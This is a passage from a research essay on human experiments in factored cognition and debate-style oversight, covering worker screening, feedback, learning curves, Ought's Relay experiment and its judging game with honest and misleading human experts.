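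The protocol did not work for the people who failed, and a researcher needs to know about those failures if ordinary people are to use it. Screening is easier to defend when the question is whether any trained staff could make the protocol work. Even then, the result should include the pass rate. In the invented case, the result would be that the protocol works well for about 40% of applicants. A team could learn more by letting a random sample of those who failed do real nodes anyway. This would show whether they could not do the work or were only slow to understand the format.

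A team comparing two protocols should screen people before assigning them to one or the other. Both groups then consist of the same kind of person, so the comparison is fair, though its results apply only to people who pass the screening test. The test can still favour one protocol. People chosen for their skill at splitting questions may suit a tree of nodes better than a debate, so a general test of careful reading would be safer. Removing people after assignment is much riskier, because a hard protocol may lose more of its weak workers than an easy one does.

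Screening can also make it hard to tell how long training takes. For MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues required each worker to have completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, then chose the best performers on preliminary tests. They used 24 people to write questions, only four to split them into parts, and ten to answer the parts. The four who split the questions already knew BREAK's format, so their work cannot show how well a newcomer would do after an hour's instruction.

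Although the workers were experienced, the researchers corrected 14% of their decompositions, mainly because the format was wrong or a step could not be answered from Wikipedia, the required source. BREAK could not have revealed this second problem, because nobody had to answer its steps. As *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, the dataset has verified answers only to the main questions. Because a well-formed step can still be useless to the person who receives it, qualification tests for decomposers would be more informative if another worker had to answer the applicant's subquestions.

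Applicants who use a language model may pass a qualification test without being able to do the task themselves. A short test on a video call would make this harder, though it would slow recruitment.

### Practice with feedback

Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, combined instruction and testing in a procedure they called Gated Instruction. Mechanical Turk workers read sentences from the news and marked whether each one stated a relation, such as a person's nationality or place of birth. A tutorial explained one relation at a time and gave practice sentences with immediate feedback. Workers had to correct every error before going on. They then took a test of five questions with known answers, and those who got most of them wrong had to leave.

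Another team had previously used crowd workers to label the same sentences, so Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two sets of labels on a random 200 sentences. Precision, the share of marked relations that were correct, was 0.50 in the earlier work and 0.77 with the new procedure. Recall, the share of relations present that workers marked, rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Two workers labeling the same sentence agreed 88% of the time on average.

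The earlier team had also planted questions with known answers, discarded careless work and taken a majority vote of five workers, so looser screening and pooling answers had not been enough. But Liu and colleagues introduced the tutorial and the stricter screening together, and did not report how many workers the screening removed. Their results therefore cannot show how much the remaining workers had learned.

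Some of what the workers learned was a rule about what to count. Under the official guidelines, a sentence that says someone works in a city is not evidence that they live there, even if that is likely. Many sensible people would get this wrong without the tutorial, which taught the same guidelines that the researchers used for scoring. Workers could therefore improve their precision by learning the rule, without understanding the sentences any better. This is harmless as long as the rule is part of the published protocol, but it would be misleading to describe the gain as better judgment.

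Workers can also assess their own work instead of getting feedback from a program or an expert. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked 207 Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. All saw instructions with the main criteria for a good review and examples of good and bad ones. One group got no further help. Another assessed each of its own reviews against a checklist. In the third, a member of the research team assessed each review while the worker wrote the next one, and the worker read the assessment before starting the review after that. An expert who did not know which group each review came from rated the reviews from 1 to 9. The averages were 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with outside feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment.

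Self-assessment thus worked at least as well as outside feedback, and it does not need an assessor. Most of the benefit apparently came from the checklist, even though people rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did. The equivalent in a decomposition experiment might be to ask workers, before they submit a subquestion, whether a stranger could understand it without seeing the root question.

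The loss of workers makes these figures much less certain. The final analysis covered only 105 of the 207 workers. Attrition was 47% without feedback, 61% with outside feedback and 78% with self-assessment, and the groups that lost more people also had higher ratings. Dow and colleagues acknowledged that weak workers may have left when they realised that someone would assess their work or that the task would take more effort. Changes over the series of reviews are better evidence of learning. In an analysis that allowed for differences between workers, ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each review under self-assessment and stayed flat without feedback. However, ratings by a separate set of crowd workers showed no significant difference between the three groups.

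People can also learn too narrow a lesson from feedback. In the web search experiment, people who solved a question and then saw an expert's solution learned not to stop partway and give the answer to an intermediate step. On one test question, such answers made up 16% of their errors, compared with 39% of the untrained group's. This lesson would be valuable in a tree of nodes, where a worker who returns the answer to a subquestion has not answered the node. But on a question where this mistake did not arise, only 26% of the trained group answered correctly, compared with 43% of the untrained group. Doroudi and colleagues suspected that the trained workers had looked only at what they got wrong and ignored the rest of the expert's method. Those who got the training questions right may have decided that they were doing well enough.

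Supervised practice carries a further risk in decomposition, because the supervisor usually knows the whole problem and can give parts of it away. Suppose a worker asks for the length of a frog and the trainer replies that length is not enough because the next person needs a volume. The worker learns to ask what the answer is for, but also learns something about the rest of the tree. Trainers can avoid this by using practice problems that will never appear in the experiment.

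### Checks on real work

Training and selection continue after workers start on real nodes. For BREAK, experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions (about 11% of the total) as they came in, and only workers who were consistently at least 90% correct could continue. At the end, experts judged a random 500 decompositions and found 97.4% correct, including 3.6% that workers could have broken down further. The experts had written the guidelines themselves, so they were well placed to apply them but less likely to notice any faults.

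The 97.4% figure describes people who had passed the test, been kept on after the reviews, and had a lot of practice. The 64 workers completed an average of about 1,300 decompositions each, which comes to roughly 44 hours of work per person at the pay rates that Wolfson and colleagues reported. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the same people did in their first hour.

Checks cost money, so Gated Instruction made them less frequent the longer a worker stayed accurate. Workers labelled sentences in batches of 20, and the second, fourth and eighth batches contained five hidden questions with known answers. Anyone who scored below 80% on the latest ten hidden questions had to stop. Liu and colleagues had found that people who started well stayed accurate for the whole session. Sessions had at most ten batches, so the finding may not hold for contractors who do the same work for months.

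Hidden questions work only where someone knows the right answer, so they suit a judge deciding whether a quotation supports a claim much better than they suit a decomposer. There may be many good ways to split a problem, and the researchers may not have thought of the best one. A check that accepts only the expected split would train workers to reproduce the researchers' strategy, and the researchers could then no longer tell from the experiment whether workers can find a strategy themselves.

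MoNaCo relied partly on agreement between workers. Two workers answered each question that asked for a list, and the researchers accepted the overlapping items only if the lists matched closely enough. For questions with a single answer, they compared one worker's answer with that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked another worker only if the two differed. This saved a lot of work, but a mistake shared by the worker and the model could go undetected. A worker who secretly used the same model would have passed nearly every time. Agreement checks can also penalise a worker who notices something the others missed.

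It is worth paying a second worker to try a question when the first calls it unanswerable without a good explanation. In this project, workers marked 5,363 intermediate questions as impossible to answer from Wikipedia and had to explain why. For 2,398 of them the explanation was poor or missing, so Wolfson and colleagues gave the question to someone else. The number of unanswerable questions then fell by 1,280, or more than half of those reissued. If the researchers had accepted the original responses, they would have counted these 1,280 questions as failures of the decomposition rather than of the worker.

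MoNaCo also showed each worker the full original question, to help with ambiguous wording. This was reasonable for building a dataset, but factored cognition requires people to work without that help. The accuracy of MoNaCo's intermediate answers is therefore poor evidence about how isolated workers would perform. An experiment could measure the effect by showing the original question to only half of the workers.

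Researchers can screen problems as well as people. Wolfson and colleagues collected 1,851 questions for MoNaCo and kept the 1,315 that passed decomposition, answering and validation. Dropping the other 536 made sense for a benchmark, which needs verified answers. In an experiment on whether decomposition works, the same screening might have removed some of the cases where it failed.

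## How performance changes with practice

Workers go on learning after their training ends, and they learn several things at once. They get used to the interface, so they no longer have to search for the button that sends a subquestion. They learn the subject, so a judge who has seen forty arguments about film reviews knows how critics usually hint at disappointment. They may also learn to do their part in a way that helps the whole task, for instance by spending the last two minutes of a turn on notes for the next person instead of on their own idea. Only this last ability, conveniently called decomposition skill, is specific to decomposition, because familiarity with the interface and the subject would also help someone solving the whole problem alone.

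### Learning the software and the subject

Getting used to the software can take longer than doing a task. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) reports a trial of microtask programming, in which developers build a program by completing many small, separate tasks. Even after finishing the tutorials, participants took an average of 24 minutes to submit their first task. The median task time was about four minutes for writing and testing code, and three for reviewing someone else's code. Participants spent 10.5 of their 31.5 total hours on other things, such as exploring the environment, tasks they skipped and a final survey. A half-hour experiment would mostly have measured how quickly people learn the software.

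Each worker needs most of this starting time only once. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020) reports that six crowd workers who tried the same approach on a real company project spent much of their starting time understanding the workflow and setting up tools. The researchers expected a second project to need less. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020), a summary of this and two related studies, adds that developers needed time to grasp the concepts behind the approach before they became productive. Grasping those concepts sounds closer to decomposition skill than to learning the interface, but a single figure for starting time combines the two.

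An experimenter can remove much of the interface learning by having people practise with the software before the first real task. In *WorkArena++*, Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) measured a human baseline on office tasks meant for AI agents. Most of their 15 volunteers had little or no experience with the business software. After a 15-minute video and 15 minutes of free exploration, they succeeded on 93.9% of the tasks. The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the half hour helped. Still, any remaining trouble with the software can have lowered the success rate by at most about six percentage points.

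Knowledge of the subject is harder to deal with in advance, because people acquire it from the nodes they work on. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in Mosaic with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Ought was confident afterwards that these participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, given somewhat more practice and more time per question, but added that getting this far had taken repeated work on this particular kind of problem. The participants had presumably learned both how to split a question and how the SAT works, such as what a tempting wrong option looks like. Measuring how much they had learned of each would require testing them on a different kind of problem.

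### The shape of the learning curve

Psychologists usually describe how practice speeds people up with a formula:

T(N) = a + b N^(-c)

Here T(N) is the time a worker takes on their Nth node. The constant a is the time that practice cannot remove, b is the extra time the worker needs on the first node, and c determines how quickly that extra time shrinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 3 minutes, b is 9 minutes and c is 0.5. The worker spends 12 minutes on the first node, 6 minutes on the ninth and 3.9 minutes on the hundredth. A practised person who solves whole problems alone does the same amount of work in a steady 5 minutes. Decomposition then looks slower at every node up to the twentieth and faster from the twenty-first. The decomposition worker's total time doesn't fall below the solo worker's until node 68.

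With the same worker and protocol, an experimenter who stopped after 20 nodes would find an average of 6.4 minutes and report that decomposition takes 28% longer. An experimenter who measured only nodes 81 to 100 would find an average of just under 4 minutes and report that it takes 21% less time.

Practice won't always make decomposed work as fast as solo work. If a were 6 minutes instead of 3, the decomposed work would always be slower, however long the worker stayed. Part of a is the time it takes to read a node and write something that a stranger can understand, and solo workers avoid most of this. In Ought's sessions, a reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours of decomposed work. Those workers had only a few hours' experience, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of the extra time would remain after practice.

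*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) recounts the formula's contested history. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments, on tasks ranging from simple movements to problem solving. They averaged each data set over its participants and found that a power function, like the one above, fitted all 15 better than an exponential one. Under an exponential function, T(N) = a + b e^(-cN), each node removes the same share of the time that practice can still save, while under a power function that share keeps falling. In *Learning by Chunking* (1982), Rosenbloom and Newell proposed that the power law results from chunking, in which people learn to handle recurring groups of elements as single units.

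In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the power law of practice. They fitted curves to each person's data separately, using 17 data sets, and found that an exponential function was better than a power function in most cases. They argued that the power function was largely a product of averaging.

An invented example shows how averaging can do this. Two workers each start 8 minutes above their best possible time. With every node, the fast learner loses half of the remaining excess and the slow learner loses 5%. Both follow exponential curves, so neither one's rate of learning changes. Yet their average excess drops by 27.5% after the first node and by only about 5% per node ten nodes later, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that people learn quickly at first and then lose much of their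 ability to improve. *Rule Learning and the Power Law* reports a similar pattern among 14 people doing a scheduling task, where the smooth power curve appeared only after the researchers averaged over people.

Evans and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets with better statistical methods and again favoured exponential curves, in 15 of them. In 11, the best description was an exponential with a delay, in which people improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Evans's three colleagues were Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, so this is not independent confirmation, but the methods did address two of the main objections to their earlier work.

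In a decomposition experiment, the choice of curve matters most for predicting how good workers will eventually become with practice. Evans and colleagues describe one person learning a complicated sequence of key presses. The exponential curve predicted a typical time of 1.71 seconds after long practice, while the power curve predicted an implausible 0.11 seconds. Because predictions from the same data can differ by a factor of more than 15, a team should be very reluctant to estimate the eventual level of performance, a, from its workers' first few weeks. It would be safer to keep some workers on until they stop improving.

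The laboratory tasks were also simpler than most nodes. Participants typically got rest breaks and learned the best strategy at the start, and long plateaus tend to disappear under those conditions. Nobody can tell a new decomposer the best strategy, because the experiment is partly a search for one. Evans and colleagues also studied a difficult kind of alphabet arithmetic in which people sometimes switch to a much quicker method, and found sharp jumps in 71% of the practice records. Decomposers who suddenly see a better way to split a problem may well improve in jumps too.

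The curves describe time, but researchers who study supervision care more about accuracy. A formula for accuracy needs some changes because, as *Power laws of learning and forgetting* points out, a probability cannot exceed 1. A judge who is right 95% of the time at the start also has little room to improve. Speed is informative only alongside accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), crowd workers went from 4.5 seconds per check to under 3.4, about 25% less time. A judge might achieve the same reduction by recognising weak arguments sooner or by no longer reading to the end.

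### Relay

Lack of practice complicated the result of Ought's Relay experiment. From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. One example asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The problems needed both a mathematical idea and working code, and each would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

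The first player saw only the problem. They wrote notes in a shared document and code in an editor next to it, and the next player took over both. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Ben Goldhaber, who built the software and ran the experiment, wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if they didn't have to write subquestions.

Players began 40 problems and solved four. Ought's 2018 report gives 98 users, 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work, while the team's 2020 account gives 103 players and 48 hours. The 2018 figures average about seven attempts, or 70 minutes, per problem, and 15 problems had fewer than five attempts. The team had expected a relay to be substantially slower than one person, so many chains probably ended before they could have succeeded, even if the method worked fairly well.

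Some unsuccessful chains also came close to a solution. After 13 attempts at the problem "A Scoop of Blancmange", one chain reached an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved. By contrast, "Prize Strings" took just three attempts to solve, with each player quickly building on the previous player's work.

Individual players had even less practice than these totals suggest. Users averaged 2.9 attempts, and a typical player made fewer because a small number of people did much of the work. Ought found that players tended to need several attempts to get a feel for the task. Programmers naturally try to get as far as possible in ten minutes, but the group does better if each player makes a small contribution and leaves the problem in a better state for the next one. Most players stopped at about the point where they might have begun to acquire this decomposition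 skill.

One player later said that on some problems he could understand the task and the work so far quickly enough to contribute. On others he opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading took his whole ten-minute turn, leaving no time even to rephrase the problem. He felt he made the most progress when someone had left a definite task. In one problem about prime numbers, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

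His experience suggests that a player's success depended heavily on the skill of the people before them. A beginner who inherits a clear task may do better than a practised player who inherits ten pages of confused notes. The benefit of practice in a relay therefore depends partly on the whole group's experience, and one experienced person among many newcomers can make only a limited difference. Some players began marking up their notes so that others could tell what to skip.

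The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. The problem was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake remained until the last player, and the team thought it had probably contributed to the chain's failure. The program had become too large for anyone to find the fault easily in ten minutes.

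More practice might have helped, since an experienced group might have checked each part of the program before building on it. But the faulty line also shows a difficulty that practice may not remove. Someone working alone for seven hours would have remembered writing that part of the program and might have suspected it when the answers came out wrong. A player with a ten-minute turn must either assume most of the existing code is correct or spend the whole turn checking it.

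The team concluded that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient at Project Euler problems than the usual way of working, and that players might improve as they developed strategies for splitting problems and coordinating. The team said "probably" because it had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Goldhaber said afterwards that he could not tell whether the difficulty came from the choice of problems, the mix of players, the software or something else.

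Differences in ability made the failures even harder to interpret. According to Ought, some participants could not have solved these problems even without splitting them up. If every player had first tried a similar problem alone, Ought could have set those people's results aside, or at least estimated how often a chain included nobody who could solve the problem. Because it lacked repeat players and relying on strangers' code was difficult, Ought switched to teams in which the same people could practise together.

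### How to measure a practice effect

The simplest precaution is to record, for every node, how many nodes the worker has already done. *Autocompletion interfaces make crowd workers slower, but their use promotes response diversity* (2017) shows why this count is useful. The researchers compared an ordinary text box with one that suggested completions. The suggestions slowed people down, but perhaps only because they were unfamiliar. Workers in both groups submitted answers faster with practice. Among those who reached the tenth question, the median delay before submitting was 8.02 seconds with suggestions and 4.178 seconds without. Comparing workers at the same count showed that practice was not closing the gap, at least over ten questions.

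Giving both groups the same number of tasks is less fair when comparing decomposed work with solo work. Adults have been solving problems alone since school, and most have never worked on a node. If both groups do ten tasks, the solo group still has far more relevant experience. A fairer comparison would let the people doing nodes practise until their results level off and report how long that took, because anyone adopting the protocol would have to pay for the same practice.

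Tasks should come in random order. Researchers naturally start with easy problems and move on to harder ones, and the rising difficulty can completely hide learning. With a random order, a worker's first ten nodes are as difficult on average as the last ten. The order within a tree is partly fixed, because a worker cannot combine answers that do not exist yet, but the team can still randomise which tree each person starts on.

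The late tasks also have to be new to the worker. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues for techniques of social influence. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. The average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28 to 3.27 per text, while the other groups' figure barely changed.

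Using identical texts guarantees that the late set is no easier than the early one, but the annotators may have remembered them. They also got faster during the main set, where every text was new, so memory cannot explain all of the gain in speed. It is less clear whether their judgments became more accurate, because there was no agreed set of right answers and a longer list is not necessarily better. Repeating items would be worse in a decomposition experiment, because a worker who remembers a problem is contaminated. A safer design uses two sets of new problems. Half the workers get set A at the start and set B at the end, and the other half get them in reverse order, so any difference in difficulty cancels out.

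Debate researchers avoid repeating questions because a judge who has seen a question before may know the answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes seven pilot experiments with human judges, each on a different set of questions. The researchers also changed the AI debaters and the length of the arguments between pilots, so the differences in accuracy do not measure how much returning judges had learned.

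Giving workers new problems helps measure the effect of practice only if enough of them stay to attempt several. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), programmers judged whether a fragment of faulty code might be causing a failure. A worker could complete up to eight batches of three questions, each about a different piece of software code, so nobody who returned saw the same code again. But at least half of the workers completed only one batch. The results therefore mostly describe beginners, which makes them useful for assessing what new workers can do but limits what they can show about practice.

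Studies should report early and late results separately for the same people. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), workers marked disease names in summaries of medical papers. Those who did at least a hundred summaries scored 0.791 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.767 for everyone who did more than ten. The difference could be due to learning, or weaker workers may have left sooner. Comparing each person's early and late work avoids this problem, but only shows how the people who stayed changed.

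Studies should also report results separately for each type of item. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that annotators tended to become more accurate as they labelled more images, but mainly on images that were "barrier-free". They may have got better at recognising such images, or just more inclined to give that answer. Judges could change in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a new judge accepts 60% of honest arguments and rejects 60% of misleading ones, and a month later accepts 80% and rejects only 40%. A test with only honest arguments would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but the judge has only become more trusting and would still be right 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

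With these precautions, a team can measure how much people improve with practice, but not which kind of learning causes the improvement. To find out, the team could have two groups practise on the same film reviews, in the same software, for the same number of hours, with one group working on nodes and the other working alone on whole reviews. Both groups would then move to nodes about physics, along with some newcomers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the newcomers get 60% of the physics nodes right, the people who practised alone 64%, and those who practised on nodes 69%. Familiarity with the software and general care in judging would account for the first four points of improvement. The other five would be evidence of decomposition skill, because only the group that worked on nodes had practised it.

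Even this test measures only workers' own answers, and in a relay the benefit of decomposition skill goes to the next person. Goldhaber's players could have improved a great deal without achieving more during their own turns. A direct test would give new players the notes and code that earlier players left after their first and tenth turns, on problems of similar difficulty, without telling them which was which. If the new players got further with the later notes and code, the earlier players would have learned something about helping the group solve a problem.

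## Whether practice leads workers to good decomposition strategies

A worker can become quick and careful at single nodes without ever finding a good way to split a problem. In 2019 Ought expected practice to produce good strategies as well. It set up factored evaluation as a game with rules and feedback, and assumed that as more people tried to win, players would work out which questions to ask in which situations. The alternative was for researchers to devise a strategy in advance, so that workers would need practice only in following it.

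### Ought's game

The judge in this game could read only 650 characters and could ask the honest and the misleading expert up to six questions. The music reviews came from Pitchfork, an online magazine. An invented round shows what the players had to learn.

The honest expert writes that the critic admires the singer but finds the album disappointing. The misleading expert writes that the critic likes the album apart from a few weak songs. The judge, Dana, asks for the quotation that best shows the critic's overall verdict. Her question opens a new node, where a second judge, Emil, sees two replies. One is "by the ninth track even that voice sounds bored" and the other is "one of the finest voices of her generation". The rules forbid inventing quotations, so both are genuine. Emil asks where each one appears. This opens a third node, where the judge's choice is easy because the experts cannot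 lie about positions either. Emil learns that the praise comes from the opening paragraph and the complaint from the last, and he picks the complaint. Dana receives it as the answer to her question and chooses the honest account.

If Emil had taken praise for the singer as the verdict, Dana would probably have chosen the wrong account even though her question was sensible. Judges therefore have to learn to ask questions that a stranger can settle. The honest expert has to learn which replies look honest to someone who knows nothing else about the review. The misleading expert also practises finding true quotations that leave a false impression.

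Players developed some interesting tactics and norms, but Ought found that many of their ways of splitting questions suited only the game's rules or the reading of Pitchfork reviews. A hypothetical judge might always ask about the last paragraph, because critics tend to give their verdict there, or ask only for quotations, because the rules guarantee that they are genuine. These habits would be little use for the questions that Ought ultimately cared about. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, adapted from a 2019 talk, uses the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery, who has no review with a verdict in its last paragraph and no guarantee that the evidence is genuine.

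*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which analyses 107 papers, separates a workflow's objective from the tactics that make it up, and treats a strategy as a way of combining tactics to reach an objective. If the objective is creative output, for instance, one strategy is to encourage diverse responses, and one tactic is to give several workers the same task. In these terms, Ought wanted strategies that would still work when the game changed, but its players had found tactics for one game.

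The game was also slow. A tree that went three levels below the root would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions if every judge used all six questions. Real trees stayed smaller, but in the unfinished tree with 42 subquestions, the participants completed only about three assignments a day between them. Players could take their turns at any time of day, so a judge might wait many hours for a reply that took a few minutes to write.

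Ought's remedy was to have the two experts agree on a single path to explore, a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. In the three-level tree above, a single path has four nodes, while the full tree has 259. Trees that small could finish, and Ought needed finished trees to learn whether a strategy reliably selected the right answer. But the result depends heavily on choosing the right path. If Dana's honest expert agrees to argue about the singer's voice, on which the two accounts hardly differ, the tree will finish quickly without exposing the misleading answer.

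### Four proposed strategies

Ought published the ideas behind four strategies in October 2019. It considered none of them sufficient alone, but thought each contained something worth developing.

Erol Can Akbaba, who appears to have been one of the participants, proposed claim validation, in which the judge splits each expert's answer into claims. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In the album example, both answers include the claim that the critic admires the singer, so Dana can ignore it and ask about the critic's overall opinion. She has to notice where the answers differ and word each claim so that another judge can test it on its own.

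Claim validation suits answers that rest on a few definite statements, but it is harder to use when the evidence is spread over a whole text. Ought later came across a film review that described one character's misfortunes at length. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, though the paragraph as a whole was positive. A judge who divided the evidence into short quotations could miss this.

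In Liam Donovan's strategy, called malicious credences, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which aspects of each answer are likely to be misleading. The experts must also supply the evidence that will most help the judge revise her beliefs. A misleading expert can claim to be 95% sure of the wrong answer, so the judge has to rely mainly on the evidence, which requires some grasp of probability.

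Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana starts at 50% and thinks the complaint about the ninth track is three times as likely to appear in a disappointed review as in a favourable one. Her probability for the honest account rises to 75%. But the expert searched the whole review for its gloomiest sentence. If 90% of disappointed reviews and 60% of favourable ones contain a sentence as gloomy as this, finding one is only 1.5 times as likely in a disappointed review, so her probability should rise only to 60%. A judge who forgets about the search will be too easily persuaded, whichever expert did it.

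Paul Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always begin by asking, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then carries out the procedure she receives. In the album example, the honest expert might tell Dana to compare each account with the critic's closing remarks, while the misleading expert might tell her to count the words of praise. Another judge has to choose between these procedures. If he follows the same strategy, he will ask which procedure to use for that choice, and so on down the tree. The questioning can end only when a choice is simple enough to make directly.

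Judges need little inventiveness under this strategy, because the experts do the planning. Judges still need to follow instructions exactly and to recognise a procedure that sounds fair but favours one answer. For example, counting words of praise sounds objective, but it would favour the wrong account of any review that is polite about a bad album.

Saunders also proposed factored justification, and Mati Roy, who helped manage Ought's contractors, had a similar idea called factored explanation. Before any judging starts, the experts write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, as a hierarchy in which smaller claims support a main claim. The judges then check the two arguments. This shifts most of the difficult work to the experts, who have to anticipate what will puzzle a reader who sees only one step.

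Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews suggests that a strategy meant to make judging simple may require skilled writers as well as practised judges. The experiment used one written argument per review instead of two competing ones. Under one of several possible rules for combining the judges' ratings, the procedure wrongly rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought found that mistakes by the experts who had written the claims or chosen the quotations contributed substantially to eight of the 12 errors. The same rule wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases at least one step was too complex for the judges.

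### Why the players may have fallen short

Ought concluded that playing the game was not the most effective way to develop strategies. This was a reasonable judgment about how to spend its time. But because the conditions for learning were poor, it would be a mistake to conclude that ordinary workers cannot find good strategies or that none exist.

One problem was that judges would find it much harder to learn whether they had asked good questions than whether they had chosen the honest reply, which the experts could in principle tell them quickly. Suppose that a judge's three questions would settle the matter if all three answers were right, but that any wrong answer leads her to the wrong conclusion. If the judges below her choose correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, she will be right only 51% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a judge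 could abandon an excellent set of questions because of other people's mistakes. Ought recognised that even skilled, well-trained workers would make avoidable errors, and planned to reduce them by giving the same node to several people.

Slow trees made it even harder to learn from results. In another invented example, one strategy gives the right answer 60% of the time and a better one 75% of the time. If a player tries each in five trees, the better strategy has a 43% chance of giving the right answer no more often than the worse one. Even five finished trees per strategy would be a lot if a tree could take two months. Ought did not report how many trees finished or how often the honest answer won, so nobody can tell whether the players were improving.

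Even a record of wins might not have shown everything the judges learned. The misleading experts were gaining experience at the same time, so the judges might have become much better at asking questions without winning more often. Testing experienced judges and newcomers against the same misleading answers would have shown this improvement. Ought also tried different rules during the year, so a tactic that worked under one version might have been useless under the next.

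Participants also spent limited time on the game. Ought had told prospective contractors that they would need to build up skill over time, and suggested five to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, but in October the participants averaged about two and a half hours. Ought had also expected skill with language to matter more than skill with mathematics or engineering. That may well be right for playing a round, but Ought later decided that a background in probability and logic helps in devising strategies. If so, it had recruited people for their skill at playing rounds and then hoped that they would also devise strategies.

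A simpler explanation for the narrow strategies is that participants had to win a game about Pitchfork reviews, so they had no reason to look for questions that would also work on medical advice. If the texts had changed every week from reviews to court rulings to instruction manuals, tactics that depended on the habits of music critics would soon have stopped working. A trial of this kind could use nodes with known answers and no further subquestions, so that players got feedback within minutes. Other workers could then try the players' written strategies on an unfamiliar kind of text, to test whether the strategies worked without their inventors' talent.

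The main obstacle may still have been the problem itself. Ought's employees also struggled to find good strategies, even though they understood the aim and were not simply trying to win. This is some evidence against blaming the contractors. But Ought thought that employees, like participants, would need to work on the problem intensively rather than now and then, so the employees' difficulty does not show what several months of full-time work would have achieved.

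### Planning by workers and by researchers

In late 2019 Ought decided that its own employees would develop the strategies. They would devise methods that they thought should consistently select the right answer and work for more than reading comprehension. Participants would then test these methods step by step, starting with trees of a single layer. This makes wrong answers easier to investigate, because the researchers know what each worker was supposed to do and can check whether they did it. But these experiments can no longer show whether workers would have found a method themselves.

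Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, gave complex jobs to workers on Mechanical Turk and let them decide how to divide the work. A worker could do a task for the price offered or split it into simpler tasks for other workers, who could split them again. Once the pieces were small enough, workers solved them and combined the results. The requester, the person who wanted the job done, could leave the crowd alone or could watch the plan develop, change tasks and ask for new solutions. In two evaluations, workers had partial success planning without supervision, and intervention by the requester improved the quality substantially.

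Turkomatic gives some support to Ought's decision, since people with a clear view of the goal improved on the crowd's plans. However, the requester could see the whole workflow and correct it for the particular job. If a supervisor did this in a factored cognition experiment, they would be supplying the overview that the workers are supposed to do without, and good results might depend on the supervisor. Ought's employees instead set out to write general methods before anyone saw the particular text. Turkomatic's evaluations also did not test whether the same workers planned better with practice, so they provide little evidence about what Ought's players might eventually have learned.

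Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, raise a more basic objection to planning in advance. They studied 22 workers in six online teams following fixed workflows for web development projects. The workflows helped teams coordinate but often stopped people from adapting the plan as they worked. 1Cademy's study notes, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, add that workers sometimes saw a better option but could not act on it. Because each person could complete a step alone, workers also tended to focus on their own step at the expense of the final product. Teams with roles instead of fixed steps could talk to each other and change course together.

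If that is right, Ought could write an excellent strategy and still fail whenever a problem did not fit it. 1Cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* recommends, among other things, letting workers revise the workflow as they go and making it easier for them to communicate. But if everyone in a factored cognition experiment could discuss the whole problem, a success would no longer show that people can solve it without knowing the whole. Web development may also need more adaptation than judging does. A change to one part of a website can force changes to others, whereas the question of whether a quotation supports a claim usually stays the same.

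Ought's 2019 game allowed some adaptation, since a judge could choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The written arguments of 2020 were much closer to a fixed workflow, and one of them had the problem that Retelny and colleagues describe. Its claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims showed that the critic was excited about the film spreading, but not that the political statement was the reason. The actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the expert responsible for rebuttals could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review. Ought suggested allowing claims and explanations in future rebuttals, but had not tried this when it published the results.

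## Fatigue, time pressure and dropping out

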